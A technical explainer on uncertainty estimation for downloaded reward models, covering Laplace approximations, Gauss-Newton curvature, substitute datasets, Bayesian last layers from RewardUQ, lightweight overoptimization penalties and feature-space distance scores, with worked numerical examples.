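Yang and colleagues presented their work at an ICML workshop in 2024. Their design follows the ensemble study that Thomas Coste, a member of the team, had led the year before. The reward model under test, the proxy, was a 70-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The gold model, which stood in for human judges, again had 7 billion parameters. The developers of AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates learning from human feedback, had trained it on human preferences.

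The experiment had four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 AlpacaFarm examples, which gave them the policy.
2. The policy wrote two responses to each AlpacaFarm prompt, the gold model chose the better one, and the proxy learned from these choices.
3. The team fitted a Laplace approximation to the proxy's adapter.
4. For each of 1,000 validation prompts, the policy wrote 12,500 responses. The proxy ranked them, with or without an uncertainty penalty, and the gold model judged the ones it picked.

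One set of 12,500 responses per prompt was enough to evaluate every smaller n as well. If N responses are sorted from worst to best by proxy score, the response in position i has the highest score in a random draw of n when the draw contains it and the other n − 1 come from the i − 1 below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top response has the highest score in half of the draws, the second in a third and the third in a sixth. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the exact average gold score of the top-scoring response over all possible draws.

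The team tried penalizing the reward r by its standard deviation, r − k√Λ, and by its variance, r − kΛ, with k set to 1, 3, 5 and 10, and to larger values in an appendix. For the same k, the variance penalty is smaller than the standard deviation penalty when the standard deviation is below 1, and larger when it is above 1.

Without a penalty, the gold score of the chosen response rose with n and then began to fall, while the proxy score kept rising. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably and performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when n was small. At very large k, the standard-deviation penalty reduced quality more than the variance penalty did. The penalty also reduced the proxy score more as n grew, so selecting from more responses led to choices with higher uncertainty under the Laplace approximation.

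An ensemble did much better than a single unpenalized model, and an ensemble with a Laplace approximation on each member did better still. For that combination, Yang and colleagues assumed that the n members' errors are independent and gave the mean score a variance of

(1/n²) Σ Λ_i(x, y).

This formula leaves out disagreement between the members' scores. If five members each have a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.2 whether they all give a response 3 points or their scores range from −5 to 11. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members share many errors. The plain ensemble used the mean score, so the comparison doesn't show whether a Laplace variance is a better penalty than the ensemble's disagreement, which Coste and colleagues had used.

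Yang and colleagues published these results as curves, with no table of scores. In their conclusion, they also claim a gain in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling. The proxy was about a ninth of the size of the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which came out a year later. The test was also easier than what someone who downloads a reward model would face. The 12,500 candidates came from the same policy that wrote the training responses, on prompts from the same project, so the uncertain responses were rare outputs from a familiar source. The team also had the original training set, which they needed for stage 3.

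Later work has mostly used the method for other purposes. For example, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of a reward model, about 512 weights, to choose which pairs people should label next.

### Why the trained weights are not enough

The weights show where the loss has its minimum but not how sharp that minimum is. Suppose a reward model has one adjustable number, the gap θ between the scores of two styles of answer. The best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, whether annotators prefer the first style in 75 of 100 pairs or in 7,500 of 10,000.

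Each pair adds 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, to the curvature, so the total is 18.75 for the small dataset and 1,875 for the large one. Ignoring the prior, the standard deviation of θ is 0.23 in the first case and 0.023 in the second. Both developers would release the same weights, so a user couldn't tell from them which standard deviation is correct.

With many weights, H is the prior's contribution λI, where I is the identity matrix, plus one matrix for each training pair. A pair that compares two Python functions adds curvature mainly along the weights that affect that comparison. The finished weights don't record the overall amount of curvature or which directions received many of these contributions.

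### What each pair contributes

To find out what H takes from a pair, drop the convention that the first response is the preferred one. Let m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and let t be 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 if they preferred y₂. The loss on the pair is

ℓ = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(m)).

Its first derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − t, which depends on the label. Its second derivative is σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which doesn't. The chain rule then gives the Hessian with respect to the weights:

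∇²ℓ = σ′(m) ∇m ∇mᵀ + (σ(m) − t) ∇²m.

The first term is the pair's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the label t is absent from it. The second term contains the label, and most implementations of the Laplace approximation drop it. One reason is that it can make the Hessian invalid as the inverse of a covariance, because it can introduce negative curvature. Another is that it averages to zero if the model's probabilities are right, since the average of t is then σ(m). When the scores are linear in the weights, as for a last scoring layer alone, the term is exactly zero. What remains is

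H = λI + Σ σ′(m_i) ∇m_i ∇m_iᵀ.

Anyone with the weights and the unlabelled pairs can compute this matrix. The order of the responses within a pair doesn't matter, because swapping them changes the signs of m and ∇m but leaves σ′(m) and ∇m ∇mᵀ unchanged. The computation still requires knowing which responses were paired, because ∇m is the difference between the gradients for the two responses.

Daxberger and colleagues describe this matrix and the Fisher information matrix as the default choices, and the two are equal for common losses. The Fisher matrix averages the squared gradient of the loss over labels that the model generates. For a preference pair, the model picks y₁ with probability σ(m), so the average of (σ(m) − t)² is again σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

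A similar matrix, the empirical Fisher, does need the annotators' labels. It weights each pair by (σ(m) − t)², where t is the label from the dataset, so the weight depends on whether the model agreed with the annotator.

| Size of the score gap | Gauss-Newton weight | Empirical Fisher weight, model agrees with the label | Empirical Fisher weight, model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
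| 2 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 0.987 |

The empirical Fisher assigns the most curvature, and therefore the most certainty, to the directions in which the model contradicts its training labels. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free?* that it remains popular because it takes less computation, even though earlier work argued against using it for optimization. A user without labels cannot compute the empirical Fisher but can compute the true Fisher, which is better founded.

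The table also shows that pairs with a wide gap add little curvature. In the Skywork model card's example about sharing apples, the gap is 19.4 points and the weight is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. About 66 million such pairs would add as much curvature as one pair with equal scores and the same gradients. If a reward model separates most of its training pairs by wide gaps, the data contribute little to H, and the user's choice of λ largely determines the variance.

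A developer who can't release human judgments could therefore still release the prompts and response pairs. A random sample might be enough, because a sum over all pairs can be estimated from a few thousand of them and the total number of pairs. But the sample would miss rare topics, so the weight directions those topics constrain would look less certain than they are. Wrong labels on the publicly sourced pairs also don't affect the Gauss-Newton matrix, which helps with the experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 variant trained on the whole pool.

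### On a substitute dataset

The derivation assumes that the gradient at θ* is zero, which holds only for the data that produced θ*. H can still be computed from any set of response pairs, so a user could centre the approximation on the released weights, sum over a substitute dataset and get a variance for every response, even though the assumption no longer holds.

For a substitute dataset the gradient g_S is generally not zero, and the quadratic has its minimum somewhere else, at

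θ* − H_S⁻¹ g_S,

where H_S is the curvature on the substitute. A Gaussian around θ* is then not the posterior for the substitute dataset, because its centre is wrong. It isn't the posterior for the original training set either, because its spread comes from other data.

In the one-number example, suppose the substitute dataset has 100 pairs and its annotators prefer the first style only 60% of the time. The gap that best fits the substitute is then ln 1.5, or 0.41. At the released value of 1.10, the gradient is 100 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 15 and the curvature is 18.75, so the quadratic's minimum is 0.8 lower, at 0.30. The best-fitting gap of 0.41 is three standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian centred on 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the released weights were trained on 10,000 pairs, that standard deviation is also ten times too large for the original data.

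A user needs labelled substitute pairs to detect this, because g_S depends on the labels. With them, the user can compute the gradient and see how far it is from zero. Some gradient is normal on the original data, since developers usually stop training before reaching an exact minimum, but a large gradient on the substitute is a sign that its annotators or topics differ from the original ones.

The substitute variance would have an exact meaning if the released model's preference probabilities were correct and annotators had labelled the substitute pairs according to them. The average gradient of the loss would then be zero at θ*, and the average Hessian would be the Gauss-Newton matrix. The variance would describe how precisely the substitute pairs determine the adapter weights. It therefore measures how well the substitute pairs cover a new response and gives no evidence about whether the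 original training set covered it.

The errors therefore vary by topic in the same way as those of an ensemble trained on a substitute. If the publisher states the number of training pairs, the user can at least correct the scale. For a model trained on 26 million pairs and a substitute of 50,000, this means multiplying the sum by 520 before adding λI. The correction works better the more closely the substitute resembles a random sample of the original. The remaining error is easiest to measure on the last layer alone, where fitting takes little compute.

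The method is also harder to apply to released models that have no adapter. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the adapter contained the weights that preference training had changed. If a developer fine-tuned the whole network, or merged the adapter into it before release, the user has to choose which weights to treat as uncertain. The user could add a new adapter and place the Gaussian over its weights, but the original preference training never changed those weights, so the user would have to choose their prior variance without information from that training.

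### Curvature without a new pass over the data

The curvature matrix H has to be computed from the original data, but not necessarily by the user. During training, Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to set the size of that weight's updates. In *L2M*, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2021) proposed using this average as the diagonal of H, so that a Laplace approximation needs no computation beyond training. Developers normally discard the average when training ends. If they published it with the weights, users could compute variances without any data.

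Adam stores a form of the empirical Fisher, v, which depends on the labels. Li and colleagues describe several ways it differs from the true diagonal. For example, Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, while the Fisher matrix squares each example's gradient first. Near a minimum the individual gradients largely cancel, so v is too small by a factor of about the batch size. To approximate a sum over the training set, a user has to multiply v by the batch size and by the number of pairs. For Skywork-Reward-V2, with batches of 10,240 and 26 million pairs, the combined multiplier would be about 270 billion.

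The average also favours recent steps and includes gradients computed at earlier values of the weights. With the usual decay rate of 0.999, the last thousand steps supply about 63% of the average. One pass over 26 million pairs in such batches takes about 2,500 steps, so v would reflect most of the data, but unevenly. A diagonal matrix also ignores the dependencies between a network's weights.

The evidence for L2M as a measure of uncertainty is thin. Perone and colleagues tested it on one artificial regression problem, a noisy cubic curve, using a network with 40 units per layer, and judged the result by eye. They warned that L2M could underestimate variance. Li and colleagues found that Adam's running average of squared gradients did about as well as the Fisher diagonal in six settings, including merging and pruning models. Those uses depend on the relative importance of weights, and many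 are unaffected by the overall scale. A Laplace variance does depend on the scale, because it compares the data's curvature with λ.

A developer could instead compute H in one pass over the training pairs before release and publish it. Users would then need no training data, and the Laplace approximation would lose nothing, because it uses the pairs only through H. In a rank-8 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a matrix with 4,096 rows has 32,768 weights. Its full curvature block would have about a billion entries, while the two Kronecker factors together have 17 million, or 67 megabytes. A model can have more than a hundred such matrices, so the file might take several gigabytes, although low-rank approximations would shrink it.

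Users with their own preference pairs could also extend a published matrix H. Because H is a sum, *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) updates it by adding the curvature of each new batch of data to the previous total. Users could do the same if they also updated the weights. But further training moves the centre of the approximation, and after a large move the published curvature no longer describes the loss around the new centre.

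*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that measures how much a model would change if it learned from its own prediction. The full version adds the new input to the training set, labels it with the model's prediction, refits the model, and compares the likelihood, the prior and the curvature before and after. Despite the method's name, only the new input gets a self-made label, and the refit uses all the original inputs and labels. The refit is repeated for every new prediction, so this version relies on the original data more than an ordinary Laplace approximation does.

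A cheaper version skips the refit and keeps the trained weights. It scores a prediction by its log-likelihood minus

½ [log det(H + H_new) − log det H],

where H_new is the curvature that the new input would add. Rodemann and colleagues list the curvature H of the original training data among the inputs to this calculation. For a preference pair, H_new is σ′(m) ∇m ∇mᵀ, and a standard identity for determinants turns the expression into

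½ log(1 + σ′(m) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m).

The product ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m is the variance that the ordinary Laplace approximation gives to the margin. If the two scores are equal and that variance is 4, the penalty is ½ log 2, or 0.35. The version that takes less computation thus transforms the usual variance and needs the same matrix.

Rodemann and colleagues tested both versions only on regression, where they report better calibration than the classical Laplace approximation on a range of tasks. In one simulation, the wider intervals from the version that needs less compute were still too narrow, because it ignores how a refit would move the weights. That version also became numerically unstable in 32-bit arithmetic with a million or more data points, though 64-bit arithmetic fixed this. For a reward model whose training pairs are missing, H remains the difficulty, because neither version can recover it from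 the weights.

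## Bayesian last layers fitted on a downloaded reward model

A Laplace approximation takes far less computation when it covers only a reward model's last layer. A user can freeze the downloaded network, run it once over some preference pairs to record their feature vectors, and do the remaining computation on those vectors. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares methods of this kind with ones that need more computation. Some of its runs freeze a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which was trained on 26 million pairs, and train new last layers on much smaller public datasets. Someone without the original training set might do much the same.

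### The Bayesian linear head

Let z be the feature vector that the frozen network computes for a prompt and response. A linear head multiplies each entry of z by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = θᵀz. The ETH Zurich team puts a Gaussian prior on the weights θ, fits them to labelled pairs, and applies a Laplace approximation. The covariance of the weights is then H⁻¹, with

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

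The sum runs over the pairs used for fitting. In each pair, z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, and the product of their difference with itself is a square matrix that records the direction in which they differ. The number w is σ′(r⁺ − r⁻), the pair's Gauss-Newton weight, which is 0.25 for equal scores and shrinks as the gap widens. The term λI again comes from the prior, which gives each weight a variance of 1/λ. The uncertainty of a response's score is

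u(x, y) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

and the interval around the score is r ± βu, where β sets its width. The team used β = 0.5 for this method. A response gets a small u when many pairs differed in the direction of its feature vector. If no pair differed in that direction, u equals the length of z divided by √λ, which is the largest value it can take.

As with an adapter, H doesn't depend on which response the annotators preferred. The experiments simplify H further by leaving out w, following earlier work on active learning in which θ, and therefore every w, changes after each batch of new labels. Without w, H depends only on the feature vectors and on which responses form a pair, so a user could compute it without a fitted head.

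Leaving out w makes u too small. Since w is at most 0.25, the data's part of H becomes at least four times too large, and u shrinks by at least half in well-covered directions. For pairs that the head scores 5 points apart, w is 0.0066, so u would be about 12 times too small. A larger β can correct a constant factor, but this factor varies with the score gaps.

The role of λ is also unclear, because the published equations average the loss over the n pairs in the training objective but sum it in H. The same λ therefore represents a prior n times stronger in training than in H. With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, the prior precision is 620 in training and 0.01 in H. The difference matters most in directions that the pairs hardly cover, because λ alone determines u there.

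### The four methods and their data

| Method | What the user trains | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on the frozen network | A Gaussian over the layer's weights |
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 small networks on the frozen network | Standard deviation of 20 scores |
| LoRA ensemble | Eight adapters, each with its own linear head | Standard deviation of eight scores |
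| Dropout | A language model, by direct preference optimization | Standard deviation of 20 scores, each with some features randomly switched off |

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response depends on how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model.

Each small head has two layers of 128 units, or roughly half a million weights if the feature vector has 4,096 entries. One pass through the frozen network supplies the features for all 20 heads, so this ensemble takes much less compute than one of fully retrained models. The heads start from different random weights, and an optional penalty on moving away from those weights helps keep the heads different where the data don't determine the score. But all 20 heads use the same features, so their disagreement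 can't reveal a mistake in the features. The Bayesian linear head has the same limitation, because H describes only uncertainty about θ.

The team used either the general-purpose Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen 3 (0.6 to 8 billion) as the base network. The LoRA and dropout methods require more computation, so the team ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The team tuned every method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. It also trained the methods on Skywork's first-generation set of 77,000 pairs and on the 273,000 pairs used for Tulu 3, an Ai2 language model. The final test was RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

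The *RewardUQ* software accepts any Hugging Face model name or a path to a local copy, so a user can try the same procedure on another downloaded model.

### Scoring an interval

The team counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let A be the accuracy, CT the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

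RS_α = CT / (A + α(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + αA).

The constant α is between 0 and 1, and the team chose 0.2. At α = 0, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, regardless of its accuracy. At α = 1, the score is CT − CF.

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 60 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. The table compares it with a model that gives the same scores but has zero-width intervals, which make it confident about every pair.

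| α | With the intervals | With zero-width intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

At α = 1 the model does better with no uncertainty estimate. The choice of 0.2 rewards useful intervals, but it is a judgment. The team acknowledges that the score may not capture everything that matters in later use. The score also depends on interval width. If every u were 20 times larger, nearly all the intervals would overlap and the score would fall to about zero.

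The two calibration measures do not penalize wide intervals. The expected calibration error compares predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies and does not involve u. The expected bound calibration error does involve u, but it counts only violations, such as an upper bound below the observed frequency. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give an error of zero. During tuning, the team required these errors to be below 0.05 and 0.01, respectively, before comparing ranking scores, so it relied on the ranking score to rule out overly wide intervals. This matters when substitute data is used, because a small dataset tends to make u too large.

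### Results by network, size and dataset

No method was best in every case. The choice of starting network made the largest difference, and the Skywork networks gave higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions than the general-purpose ones. The gain was largest for the linear head and the small heads, which can't change the features. On general-purpose Qwen 3 networks, both kinds of head did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods.

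A likely explanation is that preference training had already arranged the Skywork features so that a simple head could separate better responses from worse ones. The frozen network therefore passes on some of what it learned from the 26 million pairs, even though the user never sees them. The *RewardUQ* project page identifies initialization as the most important factor, and the team argues that most earlier studies would have benefited from starting with a reward model.

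The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, the dataset the team used to tune both. Returns diminished as the networks grew. The share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose, and the team attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in the larger models.

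Calibration varied less across the settings, with calibration error mostly below 0.10 and bound error mostly below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of small heads on general-purpose Qwen 3, whose bound error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters. In the detailed plots for two smaller Qwen 3 models, the 0.6-billion-parameter model gave most pairs probabilities near 0.5 and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 0.5.

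The team reports the ranking scores in charts and lists the settings chosen for each network in the main appendix table. For the Bayesian linear head, the chosen λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, the whole range the team tried. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes u tenfold in a direction that the fitting pairs don't cover.

### How close this comes to a test of substitute data

These runs combine a released Skywork reward model with preference pairs that are not its full training set. They show that the combination can produce useful intervals on a third dataset. But the team replaced the released head with a newly fitted one, so the software returns a new reward with lower and upper bounds for that reward. A user who wants to know whether to trust a released score of 23.0 gets an interval around a different number, possibly on a different scale.

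The experiments also lack a baseline. To measure how much substitution degrades u, one would compute u from the original pairs and from a substitute, then compare both results with the released model's errors. The team did not have this comparison for the 26 million Skywork pairs. Its results are also averaged over the RewardBench categories, which can hide intervals that are too narrow on one topic and too wide on another.

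The data used to fit the last layer may also overlap with the reward model's original training data. Skywork's first-generation set was the seed for the larger collection, so it is more a partial copy of that collection than a substitute for it. UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 pairs are public, and Skywork's collection comes from public sources, so the collection may include them too.

The team left out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training a policy. The ranking scores therefore don't measure how the intervals behave on text that a policy has learned to write for a high reward. The team also calls for more theory and for tests on more methods, model families and datasets.

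Researchers could test substitution directly with public material. Ai2's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was trained on the Tulu 3 and Skywork sets, two of the three datasets in these experiments. A researcher could keep its released head, compute H once from those training pairs and once from UltraFeedback, and measure how much u differs on each topic.

### Keeping the released head

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), kept the trained head and added an uncertainty estimate to its score. They write that the method is easy to add to any trained reward model. Their estimate is

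u(x, y) = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ (e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ).

Here e is the feature vector of the new response, e_c and e_r are those of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, and b is a constant. The sum runs over the preference data used to train the reward model, so a user with only the weights can't compute M. Computing M doesn't require labels, though, or a record of which responses formed a pair.

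The formula comes from a bound on the reward's error, which assumes an infinitely wide network with a well-behaved kernel. The bound also contains a constant, which the formula omits because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses. In practice, b² is treated as a setting to tune.

M sums over the responses' features, whereas H sums over the differences between paired responses. Suppose 100 pairs all have the feature vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The two responses never differ in the first feature, so the labels give no information about its weight. With λ = 1, a new response at (7, 0) gets u = 7 from H with any w, but only 0.16 from M with b = 1, because the 3s add to M but cancel in H. If every response to the new prompt has a 7 in the first feature, the large value from H reflects only a shared offset, which M mostly leaves out. If a competing response has a 3 there, their ranking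 really is uncertain, and the value from M is too small to show it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with reward models and policies based on LLaMA-7B. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and flipped 30% of its labels at random. They then trained policies with no penalty for drift, to provoke severe overoptimization, and compared the uncertainty with the gap between the two reward models' scores. The table gives the correlations for a dataset of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit summaries.

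| Source of the uncertainty | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer features of one 7-billion-parameter model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The last-layer estimate did at least as well as an ensemble that needed three times as many large models. The correlations seem to be between averages tracked during training, where both quantities rise as the policy drifts. A correlation of 0.99 between such averages is good evidence that the method can signal overoptimization, but much weaker evidence that u can identify the less reliable of two responses to the same prompt.

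The policies trained with a penalty based on u give some evidence about that. GPT-4 compared their responses with those from unpenalized policies, and human annotators decided the unclear cases. The penalized policy won on 50 of 100 summaries and lost on 30. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 67 and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Another method trains the policy against a worst-case head instead of penalizing each response separately. Among all heads within a certain distance of the released one, measured with M, it uses the head that gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference answers. On summaries, it beat the separate penalty by 67 to 30. It also relies more heavily on M, because M determines which alternative heads count as plausible.

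In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replaced M with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares a new feature vector with stored examples. They built it from 2,000 randomly chosen training points. Its uncertainty also rose with the gap between the two reward models, but on the summaries it rose too early, while the models' scores still agreed. A publisher could release 2,000 feature vectors of 4,096 entries in a file of about 33 megabytes. The file would need no labels or scores, because the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the training outputs.

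### A substitute that covers other directions

Keeping the released head and computing H from a substitute dataset introduces two kinds of error. One occurs when the two responses in each substitute pair differ in other directions than those in the original pairs did.

Suppose a model has two features. The 400 original pairs all differ by (1, 0), perhaps because they compare correct code with faulty code, and the 400 substitute pairs all differ by (0, 1), perhaps because they compare polite replies with rude ones. For simplicity, let w be 0.25 for every pair and λ be 1. The original pairs add 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the entry of H for the first feature, making it 101, and leave the entry for the second feature at 1. With the substitute pairs, the first entry is 1 and the second is 101. The last column of the table is for a mixed substitute, with 200 pairs of each kind.

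| Feature vector of the response | u from the original pairs | u from the substitute | u from the mixed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| (2, 0) | 0.20 | 2 | 0.28 |

For the response at (0, 2), the original data leave the score as uncertain as it was before training, but the substitute makes it look ten times more reliable. For the response at (2, 0), the error is reversed. Suppose the response at (2, 0) scores 3 and the one at (0, 2) scores 4. Subtracting a penalty of one u from each score gives 2.8 and 2.0 with the original pairs, so the better-supported response at (2, 0) wins. With the substitute, the results are 1.0 and 3.8, so the penalty wrongly favours the response at (0, 2).

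The mixed substitute gives both responses the same u, so the penalty doesn't change their order. A broad dataset makes the model look reliable on every topic the dataset covers, including those missing from the original pairs.

In general, if H_O and u_O come from the original pairs and H_S and u_S from the substitute, (u_S/u_O)² lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H_S⁻¹H_O. In the example these are 1/101 and 101, so u_S can be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. A user without H_O can't compute these limits and knows only that, for a given λ, u_O is at most the length of z divided by √λ, which is 2 for both responses here.

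### A substitute that is smaller

The other error comes from the number of pairs. Suppose 62,000 pairs, about as many as in UltraFeedback, replace Skywork's 26 million, and both sets are equally varied, so an average pair contributes the same curvature in every direction. The sum over the original pairs is then 419 times larger. Because u depends on the inverse square root of H, the substitute pairs make u about 20 times too large in well-covered directions.

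The factor is smaller elsewhere because λ doesn't grow with the data. The table shows u for a feature vector of length 1, with λ = 1, in directions that the average pair covers to different degrees.

| Average curvature per pair | u from 26 million pairs | u from 62,000 pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.040 | 20.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.062 | 0.79 | 12.7 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
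| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all the responses have features in well-covered directions, u is too large by nearly the same factor for each, so sorting them by u gives the correct order. A fixed threshold would still fail. For example, a rule that drops every response with u above 0.5 would drop one whose correct u is 0.1, because its computed u is about 2.

A penalty based on u can also select the wrong response if u is too large. Suppose response A scores 5 with a correct u of 0.10, and response B scores 4 with a correct u of 0.02. Subtracting the correct values gives 4.90 for A and 3.98 for B, so A ranks higher. If both values of u are 20.5 times too large, the results are 2.95 and 3.59, and B ranks higher. Dividing the penalty weight by 20.5 restores the correct choice.

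A single weight no longer works when the data cover some responses better than others. For example, one response might have features of length 3 in the direction of the table's second row, and another might have features of length 1 in a direction that no pair covers. With the original pairs, u is 0.19 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second is much less certain. With the substitute, u is 2.36 and 1, which reverses the order. Rescaling the substitute's sum, as for an adapter, corrects this example exactly because the two datasets differ only in size. If they also differ in direction, rescaling lowers the uncertainty wherever the substitute has pairs, even where the original had none.

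### Keeping the head or refitting it

| | Keep the released head and estimate H | Refit the head |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the substitute pairs | Not needed | Needed |
| What the score's weights come from | The original preference labels | The substitute labels, applied to the released features |
| What u describes | How well the substitute covers the response | How well the substitute determines the new head |
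| Effect of a smaller substitute | u is too large for the released score | The score is less well determined, and u reflects this |

A refitted head avoids both substitution errors because H and the head come from the same pairs. In the example with two features, the substitute pairs give no information about the first feature, so the prior keeps its new weight at zero. The new score therefore doesn't depend on the difference between correct and faulty code, and u = 2 is right for the new score of the response at (2, 0). But the released head had learned that difference from 400 pairs, and refitting discards what it learned. *RewardUQ* compares the refitted heads with one another but not with the released ones, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by refitting.

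Refitting can also correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which retraining only the last layer, on a smaller dataset without a misleading pattern, made a network much less dependent on that pattern. If the original annotators favoured long answers, keeping the old head preserves that bias. A new head fitted to substitute data whose annotators did not favour long answers may give length less weight, but only if the features represent length separately from quality.

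A user with labelled substitute pairs could also combine the two approaches by fitting a new head with a prior centred on the released weights θ_R instead of on zero, which means minimizing

−Σ log σ(θᵀ(z⁺ − z⁻)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_R‖².

Where the substitute has no pairs, the released weights stay as they are, so the new head would still score correct code above incorrect code. The difficulty is again λ, because using a single value treats every released weight as equally reliable, although the original pairs determined some far better than others. The correct replacement for λI in this formula is the H of the original training set.

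## Feature-space distance and density scores

A distance score rates a response as risky if its feature vector lies far from those of the training responses. It doesn't use the preference labels or the reward model's final weights. (The last-layer variance is also a scaled distance, but its matrix describes how well the training pairs determine the head.) Distance scores need less information from the original training set than the other methods do, and most need only a summary of the inputs.

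Feature-space distance and density scores come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that research, defines an OOD input as one from outside the training categories. A reward model has no such categories, so its developer has to decide in some other way how far from the training data an input must be to count as OOD.

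### Four ways to measure distance

To build a distance score, a developer

1. runs every training response, with its prompt, through the reward model and records the feature vector;
2. stores these vectors or a summary of them;
3. computes the feature vector of a new response and its distance from the stored data;
4. flags the response if the distance exceeds a threshold, or subtracts a multiple of the distance from the score.

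Let z₁, …, z_N be the training vectors, each with d features. Their mean μ and covariance C are

μ = (1/N) Σ z_i and C = (1/N) Σ (z_i − μ)(z_i − μ)ᵀ.

The simplest score is the distance to the mean, or centroid, ‖z − μ‖. A cosine version, 1 − zᵀμ/(‖z‖‖μ‖), compares only the directions of the two vectors. Both treat every feature alike, even if the training responses vary widely in one feature and hardly at all in another.

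The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by scaling each direction by its spread in the training data:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)].

A developer can also fit a Gaussian density to the vectors and treat low density as a warning. The log-density is

−½ [D(z)² + log det C + d log 2π].

Only D(z) varies from one response to another, so a single Gaussian ranks responses exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

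The nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest ‖z − z_i‖ over all training vectors. Many implementations use the distance to the tenth or fiftieth neighbour instead, so that one odd training example can't make a strange response look familiar.

The scores can disagree badly. Suppose a model has two features, the first of which perhaps separates code from prose. Its training responses fall equally often at (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their covariance matrix has 25 and 1 on its diagonal.

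| New response | Centroid distance | Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian log-density | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), identical to a training response | 5.10 | 1.41 | −4.4 | 0 |
| (0, 0), between code and prose | 0 | 0 | −3.4 | 5.10 |
| (0, 5), far out in the second feature | 5.00 | 5.00 | −15.9 | 6.40 |

The centroid distance is slightly larger for the familiar response than for the one at (0, 5). The Mahalanobis distance ranks those two correctly but gives the best possible score, zero, to (0, 0), where there is no training data. Only the nearest-neighbour distance shows that (0, 0) is far from any training example.

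Classifier researchers often reduce the problem by storing a mean for each class and using the distance to the closest one. For a reward model, treating preferred and rejected responses as two classes would require the preference labels, and the classes would mean little, because a response that lost one comparison may be better than a response that won another.

### What a publisher could release

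| Score | What the user needs | Size with 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | The mean | 4,096 numbers, 16 kilobytes |
| Mahalanobis distance or Gaussian density | The mean and covariance | 8.4 million numbers, 34 megabytes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, 77,000 pairs | 154,000 feature vectors | 631 million numbers, 2.5 gigabytes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, 26 million pairs | 52 million feature vectors | 213 billion numbers, 852 gigabytes |

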